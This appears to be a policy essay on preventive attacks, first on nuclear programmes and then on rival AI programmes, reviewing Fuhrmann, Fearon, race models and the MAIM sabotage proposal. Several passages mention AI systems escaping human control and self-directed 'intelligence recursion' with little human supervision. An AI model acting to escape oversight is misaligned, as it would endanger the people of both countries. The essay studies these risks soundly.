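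Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941. Excluding Iran, the chapter also describes near-attacks on states without a bomb that involve seven pairs of countries, and several of these cases are little known. Egypt had plans to destroy Israel's reactor at Dimona in 1967. In the 1980s, the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, but India abandoned it at the last minute. In the 1970s, the Soviet Union asked the United States to help attack a South African plant, but Washington declined.

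Three things made a state more likely to attack a nuclear programme or seriously consider it: a history of violent conflict with the other state, a highly autocratic government there, and divergent foreign policy interests. The regression coefficient for violent conflict is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. Chance is an unlikely explanation for this result (p = 0.005), but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. FORRT's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, an entry in a database of replications, records that other researchers reran the original data and code in 2020 and got the same estimate. The rerun confirmed the calculation but did not test whether other methods or a different set of cases would give the same result.

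In an earlier version of *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) reported that, surprisingly, neither the prospect of retaliation nor fear of international condemnation seemed to deter attackers. States would accept substantial harm to themselves if they found the threat serious enough.

This is hard to reconcile with North Korea in 1994, and Fuhrmann writes in his own chapter that the United States spared the Chinese and North Korean plants partly because the consequences of an attack looked too serious. One likely reason for the conflict is that most of the attacks took place during wars, when a country already under fire has little more retaliation to fear from adding a reactor to its target list. Another is that the study counts plans as well as attacks. Kennedy asked for a plan despite the serious consequences expected from an attack, and those consequences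 later helped to dissuade Johnson from carrying one out.

Having the bomb is the greatest deterrent to attack, but the study could not show this because it left out targets that already had one. This omission also makes the study a weak guide to any attack on a nuclear power's AI programme. In wider data on military conflict, a state's risk of being attacked rises as it gets closer to a weapon and falls sharply once it has one. Attacks on the nuclear sites of nuclear-armed states have been very rare. Iraq fired Scud missiles at Dimona in 1991, when Israel was widely thought to have the bomb, and missed by a long way.

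### What sixteen attacks achieved

The same two political scientists, Fuhrmann and Kreps, also studied how attacks affected the programmes. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012) summarises both studies. The second covers 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007, which is a smaller sample than it sounds. The attacks targeted only four countries' programmes. Seven were Iraqi raids on Iran's unfinished power reactors at Bushehr, and four were Allied operations against a single heavy water plant in Norway and its output. The others were one Iranian, one Israeli and two American attacks on Iraq, and the Israeli raid on Syria. The study counts both the sinking of one ferry and the whole bombing campaign of 1991 as single attacks.

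An attack can delay a programme directly by destroying an essential plant. It can also cause delay indirectly if the target switches to a method it has not mastered, if the attack scares off foreign suppliers, or if inspectors get better access afterwards. Even if an attacker destroyed every essential plant, the delay would by one estimate be only five to ten years, because engineers build a second plant faster than the first. India took more than a decade to build its first enrichment plant and five years to build its second.

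The wartime attacks mostly did less than the attackers hoped. In November 1943 about 200 American bombers dropped more than 700 bombs on the Norwegian plant, and 12 did useful damage. Iraq began bombing Bushehr in March 1984 and did no serious harm to the reactors until November 1987. In 1991 Iraq had three times as many nuclear facilities as American planners thought, and the bombers never hit its centrifuge site at Rashdiya because nobody had found it.

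The two peacetime raids, on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, look better. Syria lost a type of reactor that takes about six years to build on average. It also had to admit inspectors, who had previously paid its programme little attention. The two authors largely agree with Tamsett that Iraq's switch to enrichment held its programme back. Only seven of the 18 countries that had tried to enrich uranium with centrifuges had succeeded. The two authors add that France never rebuilt Osirak.

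They also doubt that France would have reported any cheating at the reactor. But if Reiter and Braut-Hegghammer are right about Osirak, Syria is the only clear peacetime success.

At the time of the raids, Iraq and Syria were years from a bomb and each had its essential equipment in one place, so a single attack could destroy it. Fuhrmann and Kreps point out that an attack is also hardest to justify at this stage, because the threat is still remote. Evidence of the other side's intentions is usually thinnest then as well.

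### The leader's own beliefs

Presidents who had much the same intelligence about a nuclear programme have reacted to it differently. Whitlark (2021) argues in *All Options on the Table* that leaders' existing beliefs about nuclear weapons explain the difference.

In the 2017 article that set out the argument, Whitlark separates considering force from using it. A leader considers force by having part of the security bureaucracy study whether an attack is feasible. Pessimists, who expect the spread of nuclear weapons to end badly, do this readily. Optimists, who expect the fear of nuclear war to keep new nuclear states cautious, don't consider force if they also think the particular rival can be deterred. Whitlark treats Kennedy as the model pessimist and Lyndon Johnson as a "weak optimist" who didn't feel threatened enough by a Chinese bomb to accept the consequences of stopping it.

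The comparison is clever because the country, the adversary and most of the advisers stayed the same when Johnson took over in November 1963. Volpe (2018), in *Article Review 91*, finds the argument compelling but sees several problems with it. Johnson inherited the studies that Kennedy had ordered, so he had no need to ask for new ones, and by the autumn of 1964 he may have thought it was too late. After the Chinese test he appointed a committee of outside advisers that examined force among other options. The advice he had approved before the test had not completely ruled out force either. It therefore seems more likely that Johnson considered force and rejected it.

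Volpe's broader objection is that optimism is rare among American officials, but attacks are even rarer. Whitlark lists five presidents who did not consider force against a clear threat: Truman, Johnson, Carter and both Bushes. It is not obvious that all five were optimists. The elder Bush's officials would not consider force against North Korea because they feared that even discussing it would spoil their diplomacy, and several of them were well-known pessimists. The younger Bush's inclusion for Syria is also odd, because he had invaded Iraq four years earlier and seems to have weighed an attack on the Syrian reactor before deciding against it. According to Fuhrmann, Bush's memoir says that bombing the reactor would have been militarily simple but would have caused "severe blowback".

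According to Georgia Tech, her university, Whitlark finds that the argument also works well for Israeli prime ministers, who have wide latitude in these decisions. Begin fits, since he overruled colleagues who had seen the same intelligence. Explanations of this kind can be circular, because a historian who knows that a leader ordered an attack will easily find earlier speeches that sound like a pessimist's. The theory is most convincing when leaders put their beliefs on record before taking office, as Kennedy did.

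### What voters will support

Democratic leaders also have to think about the public. *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (Tomz and Weeks, 2013) reports survey experiments in the United States and Britain. Respondents read about a country developing nuclear weapons and said whether they would support a military strike on its nuclear sites. The researchers chose at random whether to describe the country as a democracy. In both countries, support for a strike was more than ten percentage points lower when the target was democratic. Respondents found a democracy less threatening and had stronger moral doubts about bombing it, but they did not expect the strike to cost more or to be more likely to fail.

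Because the description was assigned at random, this is better evidence of cause and effect than any comparison of historical cases. It also fits the record, since every non-nuclear state that has come under attack was undemocratic. But researchers disagree about what respondents understood by "democracy". According to *Trigger Warning* in National Affairs, Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy argue that the word leads Americans to picture a mostly white country, and that this explains much of their reluctance to attack democracies. The result may also not hold in other countries. In a similar experiment in Brazil and China, United Nations approval affected support for force more than democracy did, and Chinese respondents did not seem to distinguish between democracies and other states once the researchers accounted for UN approval.

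A poll about a hypothetical strike is also weak evidence of support for the war that might follow. According to Vance, his party lost the 2026 elections because of the war with Iran.

### Cases that attackers chose

States choose which programmes to attack, so past attacks are a biased sample. Suppose an attack would carry a 5 per cent risk of war for half of all programmes and a 50 per cent risk for the other half. If governments can tell the two groups apart and attack only the first, about one attack in twenty will lead to war. A government that used this record to judge an attack on the second group would underestimate the risk tenfold. The quiet aftermath of Israel's 1981 and 2007 raids partly reflects its choice of moments when the risk was low.

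Even without this problem, two raids that did not lead to war would be weak evidence that the risk was low. If each had carried a 50 per cent risk of war, there would still have been a one-in-four chance that neither led to war.

Selection bias can also make attacks look less useful than they are. Governments tend to bomb the programmes that frighten them most, and those often belong to determined leaders who would have pressed on anyway. Saddam, who wanted a bomb well before 1981, may be an example.

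No one can observe what would have happened without an attack. None of the four countries in the study of 16 attacks has built a bomb, but they might have failed to build one anyway. By that study's count, 22 countries had run weapons programmes since 1942 and only 10 had succeeded, so at least eight others failed or gave up without anyone bombing them. The Allies also conquered Germany, and inspectors dismantled what was left of Iraq's programme after it lost a war, so the outcomes in those two countries were at least partly the work of armies and inspectors.

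### Does Iran fit?

In January 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps wrote that an attack on Iran was less likely than the press implied. They argued that Iran was an autocracy, which explained why others talked about attacking it, but that neither Israel nor the United States had a history of open war with it. The attack came more than thirteen years later, after Israel and Iran had fired directly on each other's territory in April and October 2024. Iran's case fits well with the earlier findings about which countries get attacked. Fuhrmann had also named the closing of the Strait of Hormuz as a likely reprisal. Trump attacked anyway, which supports the claim that leaders accept severe consequences when they see a serious threat, unless he underestimated those consequences.

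Their doubts about whether a strike would work have a more mixed record. They warned that the programme was spread over several sites, that some might be secret, and that Iran had the expertise to rebuild fairly quickly. The warning about secret sites was a good one, given that inspectors still cannot locate the Isfahan plant. But the attackers reached all the enrichment plants known to be working, and Iran has shown no sign of rebuilding them.

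Iran fits the earlier findings least well on inspections. Those findings suggested that an attack would bring more scrutiny, as it did in Syria, or at worst change little. In Iran, it ended most of the existing scrutiny. Syria had one ruined building left to show inspectors and acknowledged no nuclear plants, whereas Iran still had uranium that could be a target and an enemy who repeatedly said he might attack again.

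Neither of the first two peacetime raids led to a war between attacker and target. The third, in 2025, was followed by one within nine months, though how far the raid caused the war is open to argument.

Whitlark's theory can explain why Trump bombed a programme that earlier presidents had only threatened, but it is less able to explain why he did not bomb Iran's nuclear plants in his first term, from 2017 to 2021. There is little sign that his views on an Iranian bomb changed much in between. By the time he bombed them in 2025, however, Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium had grown a great deal and Israel had already started the fighting.

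## What would a rival's lead in AI cost?

Leaders who considered attacking a nuclear programme knew what a bomb could do, because atomic bombs had destroyed two cities in 1945. There is no comparable evidence for AGI, and forecasts of what a rival's AGI would mean for other states range from foreign domination to a somewhat weaker bargaining position in future disputes. An attack that risked nuclear war could be worth making only if the real outcome would otherwise be close to domination.

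### Four claims about AGI

In July 2025 Karl Mueller sorted enthusiasts' claims for AGI into four groups, which he repeats in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. A state with AGI might gain military and cyber forces that no other state could resist. It might build defences that could stop even a large nuclear attack. Its economy might grow so fast that the world balance of power shifted in its favour. And it might learn to control information well enough to "reprogram" its rivals' politics.

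If all four claims were true, State A would have good reason to fear B's success. B could destroy A's missiles or ignore them, so A could no longer credibly threaten to retaliate. B could also outspend A, or bring down A's government without fighting. Mueller reports these claims without endorsing them. He does not expect AGI before the 2030s, and assumes a state would then need more than a few years to spread it through its economy and armed forces.

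### Fearon's reply

James Fearon, whose 1995 article explained the commitment problem, disputes these claims in a chapter for the same collection. A nuclear-armed state can destroy a rival's cities without first defeating its army. B could escape this danger only by destroying A's nuclear weapons before A used them, or by intercepting nearly all of them in flight. Fearon thinks AGI is unlikely to make either possible.

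A disarming strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at almost the same moment. AGI might be very good at finding them, but the attack would still depend on thousands of sensors, missiles and people all working as planned. If B had to destroy 200 targets and had an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each, it would destroy all of them only 13 per cent of the time. Even at 99.9 per cent for each, at least one target would survive 18 per cent of the time, and one submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy many cities.

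B's leaders could not check those percentages, because nobody can rehearse a surprise attack on another country's whole nuclear force. Engineers can improve an air traffic system by watching it run every day, but B would have no earlier strikes to learn from. It would have to trust simulations built on guesses, and one wrong guess, for example about how A hides its launchers, could make many shots fail at once.

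A could also make B's strike harder by building decoys and keeping more bombers in the air. Its commanders could choose between plans by tossing a coin in private, so that no computer could predict their choice. Fearon reports a colleague's suggestion that the great powers could station missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy navies could not hunt them. A could guard against hacking by disconnecting its nuclear command systems from outside networks and issuing printed tables of random codes. Even a successful hack would probably disable A's forces only temporarily, so B would still have to bomb them.

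Fearon thinks a perfect missile defence would be harder still. Even without AGI, A could use missiles that change course unpredictably, or deliver its bombs some other way. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. A desperate state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's cities, perhaps along the routes that drug smugglers use.

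If A can still retaliate, B's economic growth matters much less for A's survival. North Korea has a tiny economy, and its population is about 7 per cent of America's and 2 per cent of China's, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction in which states bid by accepting risk. The weaker side can win the auction if it cares more about the outcome, as in Schelling's contest on the edge of a crevasse. Growth and new weapons would also take time, because even if an AI designed a brilliant drone swarm, somebody would still have to build the factories and train the soldiers.

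Fearon expects AI propaganda to leave people more divided and distrustful, and thinks it far-fetched that anyone could use it to unite a country behind a chosen message. He worries more that AGI would help terrorists and small groups make biological or chemical weapons. Attacking a rival government's programme would be a poor response to that danger, which the United States and China might share an interest in containing.

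If Fearon is right, tolerating a rival's AGI would harm a nuclear power far less than the four claims imply, and probably too little to justify an attack.

### Gaps in the reply

Fearon concedes that his argument would fail if AGI could brainwash or blackmail the officers who control nuclear weapons, or a country's leaders. Isolating the computers would not help, and he is "not sure what could be done in that case." He compares such speculation to Calvinball, the comic-strip game in which players make up the rules as they go. If AGI might do anything the laws of physics permit, he argues, the only rational policy would be to destroy all work on it everywhere at once, including one's own. This is a fair reason not to plan around unlimited powers, but it does not show that mass mind control is impossible, and a leader who gave it a 5 per cent chance would still have to decide what to do.

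The reply also depends on A having time to respond. A might need years to build decoys and reorganise its forces, but B would usually need years too, to build the sensors and missiles for a disarming strike. An attack that needed only software could come much sooner. Fearon says that a state able to clear every intruder out of its own networks while disabling its rival's command systems could gain a great advantage in conventional war, at least briefly. He does not know whether this is realistic.

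Fearon accepts that states might have to restore deterrence through a costly and risky arms race. Some countermeasures, such as bombs hidden in foreign cities or missiles that nobody could contact after launch, would make a nuclear accident more likely. A should count that risk as part of the cost of toleration.

Nuclear weapons also protect a state's own survival better than they protect a small island or a distant ally, because a threat of nuclear war over the island or ally is much less credible. Fearon thinks that better targeting could help the first state with AGI to seize territory, and gives a Chinese attack on Taiwan as an example. He expects the advantage to pass to defenders once both sides have the technology, because attackers have to expose themselves as they cross ground. That shift would do little for a country that had already lost the territory.

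Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that even unjustified fears of a first strike might make states quick to attack in a crisis. Governments cannot count AI capability as they count missiles, so both sides might expect to win. One side might also have secretly hacked the other's systems beforehand. Fearon's explanation of how secrets can lead to war applies here, and AI is unusually easy to hide.

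A lead in AI might not last, however. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection, cites a RAND finding that AI companies were years away from reliably keeping out skilled state hackers, so a rival might steal the technology. Mueller thinks China's leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first because they expect to use it better. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, also describes a long competition that depends on resilience and managing risk.

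Fearon gives a strong reply to the claim that AGI would let one nuclear power conquer another, but a weaker one to the fear of losing Taiwan or facing more dangerous crises. For the United States, this puts the harm from a Chinese lead closer to Robert Johnson's estimate of the harm from the Chinese bomb than to Kennedy's. The reply leaves out the large danger that an AI system acting on its own goals could escape human control and threaten both countries, whichever had built it. Fearon says he has no considered view on such systems.

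### Is speed or uncertainty the greater danger?

A race to build AGI could also cause a war before either side succeeds. Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter of the collection that the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when neither side can tell how far the other has got. She assumes this period could last another 15 to 30 years. She notes that similar uncertainty helped cause repeated crises between the United States and the Soviet Union from 1945 to 1962. She would therefore prefer a faster race, provided each side could see the other's test results and the scale of its training. She also hopes leaders could use AGI to simulate how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade, and so make fewer mistakes.

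Brundage sees the speed of AI development and adoption as the danger. Two years before he wrote, companies sometimes held back a finished model for many months, but by 2025 they typically gave outside testers a few days or weeks. He predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If armed forces adopt AI as hastily, he fears a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides escalate before any human can stop them. He also fears that a state might attack because it expected a rival's AI to neutralise its nuclear deterrent. Brundage calls this pre-emptive war, but it would be preventive in the sense used here.

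The bargaining models support parts of both arguments. In Bas and Coe's model, the state considering an attack grows more suspicious with each period without news, so a shorter wait would mean fewer mistaken attacks. But in Powell's model, war breaks out when power shifts too fast for the rising state to compensate the declining one. A quick race would therefore be safer only if it were also open enough for the two sides to strike a bargain in time. Kreps mostly assumes this openness, and grants that a state that reveals its progress while its rival hides its own may fall behind. The corner-cutting Brundage describes suggests that competitors will not readily accept that risk.

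### Who would attack?

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) ask whether a state might go to war to keep a rival from getting AGI, or to keep AGI for itself. After considering three scenarios, they conclude that war is unlikely, though a state is more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly than to prevent one. Another version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, makes the same comparison for preventive attacks, which need not become wars.

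A state that already has AGI can have a stronger reason to attack than a state without it, even though the state without it has more to fear, because the state without it has to act on a forecast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful attack would prevent 60 units of harm to either state, and that attacking would do the attacker 40 units of harm, including the risk of a larger war. If the state without AGI is only 30 per cent sure that its rival is about to reach it, it expects an attack to prevent 18 units of harm, which is less than 40, so it should hold back. A state that already has AGI knows that AGI is possible and has seen what it can do. If it is 90 per cent sure that its rival will soon catch up, it expects an attack to prevent 54 units and should attack.

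The state with AGI might also find it easier to attack, because it could use AGI to locate targets or break into networks. A state trying to stop a rival's breakthrough would not have that help.

Such a war may be unlikely. The United States did not fight to keep its atomic monopoly, partly because its few bombs could not have stopped the Soviet army. The first state with AGI might be in a similar position. If Mueller is right that the technology would take years to spread through the armed forces, the rival might have AGI too by the time that state could use its full advantage. The rival would also probably have nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union lacked until 1949.

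### A race that disaster does not deter

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that fear of losing control of AI would not make two states slow down in the way that fear of nuclear war has restrained the great powers. In Tan's model, two players decide when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy it successfully takes nearly everything, and the other gets almost nothing. If the system goes wrong, both suffer the same disaster, whoever deployed it.

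In a simplified version, suppose two rivals, A and B, are competing for a prize worth 100. Deployment costs 10 and carries a 20 per cent chance of a disaster in which each side would lose 1,000. If A deploys first, its 80 per cent chance of winning the prize is worth 80, but it also expects to lose 200 from the disaster and spend 10 on deployment, for a net loss of 130. If A waits, B deploys and A expects to lose 200. A therefore deploys, although both sides would be better off if neither did.

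Now suppose each side would lose 10,000 in the disaster. A expects to lose 1,930 by deploying and 2,000 by waiting, so it still deploys. The difference is again 70, because A's expected loss from the disaster is the same whichever side goes first. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect".

The "suicide region" is the range of conditions in which players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. In the example, A deploys whenever the prize is worth more than 12.5, but expects to gain only if it is worth more than about 263. A bigger disaster widens the region. With the larger disaster, the second figure rises to about 2,513.

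One of the two strong assumptions behind this result is that the loser gets almost nothing. Tan writes that the winner would in effect end the loser's sovereignty. That could hardly happen to a nuclear power unless AGI removed its ability to retaliate, and Fearon argues that AGI would not. If A could still expect 90 of the 100 after a safe victory by B, deploying first would gain it only 8 and lose it 10, so it would wait. But if A kept only 50, it would still deploy. Secure nuclear forces may therefore not stop the race if the economic prize for coming first is large.

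The model also assumes that A cannot make disaster less likely by waiting. If B took more care without a competitor, even a modest fall in the chance of disaster, from 20 to 15 per cent, would make A's choice depend again on the size of the disaster. With the smaller disaster, A would expect to lose 150 by waiting and would still deploy. With the larger one, it would expect to lose 1,500 by waiting and 1,930 by deploying, so it would wait.

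Tan proposes making whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for the harm, or sharing the prize so that coming first matters less. Between states, both remedies face the commitment problem, because nobody could force the winner to pay damages or share the prize.

Players in this game can only deploy or wait. If A could also attack, the size of the disaster would matter a great deal. In the example, A should accept a loss of up to 130 to carry out an attack that was certain to keep both sides from ever deploying, and up to 1,930 if the disaster caused a loss of 10,000. A real attack would probably only delay deployment, which is worth much less. Still, a leader who accepted Tan's assumptions would see the danger of losing control as a reason to use force.

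### When both sides would rather pause

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting against the other, although both would gain from cooperating. In the model, the United States and China would grow fastest if they cooperated, but they end up sabotaging each other. Adding "wonder weapons" or the possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes the outcome worse, as does repeating the game, even though repetition often helps players cooperate. But when the model includes dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse or loss of control, the two states may have reason to cooperate in limiting the technology's spread.

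Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) modelled the same race for RAND. By Tan's account, they found that both sides could stably choose safe development if the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeded the advantage of coming first. Tan replies that the players in the RAND model decide before the race begins, when each can still hope to influence the other, whereas those in Tan's model face a rival that is already racing.

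*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case that a moratorium could be in each state's own interest. In its model, two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause and make it safer. Racing is faster but carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. A safe victory is worth 1, and a safe defeat is worth less by an amount called the winner's advantage, which runs from 0 to 1. The harm from losing control can be greater than 1, because human extinction would be worse than coming second.

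In a simplified version of the model, the two states are equally capable, a state that races beats one that pauses 80 per cent of the time, and only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe. If the winner takes the whole prize, worth 1, and both states pause, each has an expected payoff of 0.5. A state that races against a pausing rival expects 0.68, minus 0.12 times the harm from losing control, so it should pause too if that harm is above 1.5.

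A state whose rival is already racing has less reason to pause, because pausing lowers the risk of catastrophe only from 15 to 12 per cent. It should join the race unless the cost of losing control is above 7.5. The table shows how these limits change with the winner's advantage.

| Winner's advantage | Both race if the cost of losing control is | Both race or both pause if it is | Both pause if it is |
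|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (winner takes all) | Below 1.5 | 1.5 to 7.5 | Above 7.5 |
| 0.7 | Below 0.75 | 0.75 to 5 | Above 5 |
| 0.3 | Never | Below 1.55 | Above 1.55 |

In the middle range, each state would pause if it trusted the other to do the same, and would otherwise race. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Trust". If one state is well ahead, it may instead pause out of caution while the weaker state races to overtake it.

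The bottom row is closest to Fearon's view, because a state that can still protect its vital interests loses less by coming second. In that row, two equal states would never be forced to race. At the other extreme, if a racing state were certain to beat a pausing one, a state with a racing rival would race however bad losing control would be, which is Tan's result. The two models differ mainly on whether one state can make catastrophe less likely by holding back.

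The case for a moratorium has weaknesses. The 15 per cent risk is a rough figure drawn from surveys of AI researchers, who disagree widely. The model also leaves out how to check that a rival has really paused. Two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to ban superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. Their affiliation does not affect the model's mathematics, but it is a reason to examine the values chosen for its inputs closely.

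### What leaders believe

Nobody knows how large the winner's advantage would be or how much harm losing control would do, so governments will act on their own estimates. Roussel and colleagues argue that people increasingly see losing control as a serious danger. More than 30,000 people signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and in a poll that year 43 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction.

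But public concern is weak evidence of what leaders think. Rendall and colleagues report that Trump has proclaimed, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which implies a winner's advantage close to 1. In 2024 an official American commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is yet bent on racing to superintelligence, but its leaders could conclude from American statements like these that they have to.

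If stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, as Mueller argues, anyone who briefs them must decide how much to say. In his newsletter Import AI, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark sums up Burdette and Demelash's study by saying that the AI race makes war more likely "if people believe in powerful AI". Clark asks whether it is better to tell policymakers how much such AI could change the world, or to say little and hope that it brings stability when it arrives. He notes that most people would choose to tell them, but he thinks the answer is open to dispute.

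A briefing's effect would depend on which belief it changed. Suppose a leader thinks the winner's advantage is 0.3 and the harm from losing control is 1. According to the table, that leader would pause if the rival did. If advisers persuade the leader that the winner would take everything, the leader will race whatever the rival does. If they also persuade the leader that the harm from losing control is 10, pausing becomes the better choice again. But a leader who fears losing control that much and sees the rival racing anyway also has a stronger motive to attack the rival's programme.

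## Attacking an AI programme: proposals, obstacles and likely costs

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper that gives two motives for attacking a rival's AI programme: fear of losing control of AI, and fear of domination by whichever state gets superintelligence first. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They predicted that states would sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, and proposed turning that threat into a form of deterrence. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked.

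### The forecast and the proposal

Hendrycks and Khoja restated the reasoning behind this prediction in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025), a reply to critics. They argue that a state with sole access to superintelligence could develop new weapons faster than anyone else, and might find a way around nuclear deterrence. It could promise to use its AI peacefully, but the commitment problem arises again, since Russia, for example, would not be reassured by such a promise from the United States.

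Hendrycks and Khoja think the most likely route to such a lead is an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems do AI research on their own and each generation designs the next. A lead of a few months could then grow too large for any rival to close. Because people would supervise very little of the work, a developer would also be more likely to lose control of the result. That risk would give even the leading state's allies reason to want the project stopped.

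They argue that sabotage is feasible because the targets are exposed. The largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that developers cannot easily put them underground. Most AI companies have poor security, and a powerful state could interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years.

The possible attacks form an escalation ladder that starts with spying and covert interference with a rival's training runs, continues through open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres, and ends in wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* includes the energy supply for AI training among the possible physical targets. In *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis writes that such a ladder gives the rival chances to back down and lets the attacker find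 out whether mild measures are enough.

The proposed steps are meant to make these attacks less likely and less dangerous. Governments would tell each other which activities would provoke them, and would work towards inspections of data centres. They would build the largest data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few civilians, and would avoid fortifying them in ways that might alarm rivals. Each state would leave its own projects open to attack. If State B began moving its data centres into mountains, State A would have to decide whether to strike before B finished, much as Begin felt he had to destroy Osirak before it started up.

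### Seeing a breakthrough coming

A state can attack a dangerous project in time only if it knows what its rival is doing. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that neither the United States nor China could know this reliably. Analysts can count chips and data centres, but a new algorithm or a better way of learning from data may matter just as much and is harder to see from outside. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost much less to develop than leading American ones. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

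A breakthrough could also come from any of several companies, and too quickly for analysts to understand it in time. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on the most advanced models. He adds that closer spying might make matters worse, because an agent who can report how near a company is to superintelligence may also be able to steal its methods. A state that expects sabotage has good reason to spread false reports that it is behind.

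The Americans might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a superintelligence project, or they might miss a real one. If real projects were rare, many alarms would be false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 5 per cent chance in a given year that a rival is running such a project. An intelligence service detects a real project 90 per cent of the time, and raises a false alarm 10 per cent of the time when there is none. If it raises the alarm, the chance that the project is real is only about 32 per cent.

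Arnold fears that each side might attack because it expects to be attacked as soon as it looks close to success. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information makes conflict more likely, but they say this danger comes from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. They are right, but this only partly defends MAIM, because a government that has prepared its attacks and announced their triggers can act on a false alarm sooner than one that has not.

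Their other answer is that the threat of sabotage would persuade states to accept inspections, which would improve the information. Abecassis finds this circular, because A would need the inspections to see the activity it was threatening to punish. A could instead threaten to attack if B refused inspectors, since a refusal is easy to observe. But B might refuse for other reasons, as Iran may have done, and A would then bomb data centres that were doing nothing dangerous.

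### Where to draw the line

Even a state with perfect information would have to decide which activity justified an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would not work. They propose the intelligence recursion instead, in which AI systems build the next generation without human help. They say disruption would clearly be warranted if a huge number of AI systems in a rival state were doing this.

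Abecassis objects that this line is blurred and comes too late. The help that AI gives researchers will grow smoothly, so B could approach full automation in steps too small for any one to justify an attack. B might even do so unintentionally, since a model trained to be good at programming will probably be better at AI research too. Its developers cannot predict exactly how much better, and they can improve it considerably after the main training. The line comes too late because once B has systems that could do the research alone, it may be very close to a decisive weapon.

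Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without exact lines. For example, American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on vital infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not specified the threshold, and no rival has tested it. Hendrycks and Khoja add that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act.

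The point about ambiguity is good, but the example makes deterrence look easier than it would be with AI. A cyberattack that blacks out a country is a single event that the victim notices at once. B could automate its research gradually and in private, and might not know when A would think it had gone too far. The reply about time is weaker. Six months might be enough for an air strike that A had already planned, but it would be a tight schedule for confirming what B was doing, demanding that B stop, and trying milder measures before force.

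### How long would sabotage work?

Abecassis also doubts that sabotage would do more than slow a determined rival. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could return to an earlier saved copy. Destroying hardware by cyberattack is also difficult when the machines differ and several organisations run them. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the simulation exercises Abecassis describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, but he had not yet seen any attack, even a physical one, halt AI development. He admits that the sample is small.

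New chips would soon make up for much of the damage from a single strike. Suppose B's stock of AI chips doubles every year, and A destroys 90 per cent of the stock but cannot stop new deliveries. B would have as many chips as before in about eleven months. After three years it would have 7.1 times its original stock instead of 8 times, a delay of about two months. B could shorten the delay by taking chips from ordinary businesses for its leading developer. A could lengthen it by cutting off B's supply or bombing repeatedly, but either would mean a longer and wider conflict.

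Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it does not prevent superintelligence. A rival that expects sabotage must spend money and effort protecting its projects. Small, early attacks would show that A was serious, and if B ignored them and refused to negotiate, A would learn something about B's intentions. In their view, deterrence needs to last only until states have a better arrangement they can verify.

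This reply rebuts the claim that MAIM would achieve nothing, but even if it is right, sabotage mostly delays a rival's programme. In a close race, a one-year delay could decide which state reached superintelligence first. B would then have good reason to see A's sabotage as an attempt to win the race, even if A said it only wanted to preserve the balance of power.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

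Under MAD, a state keeps its cities by not attacking. The RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr see no such reward for restraint under MAIM. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they write that halting one's own AI development would have essentially the same result as being attacked, "loss of the program". A state threatened with attack may therefore think it has nothing to lose by continuing.

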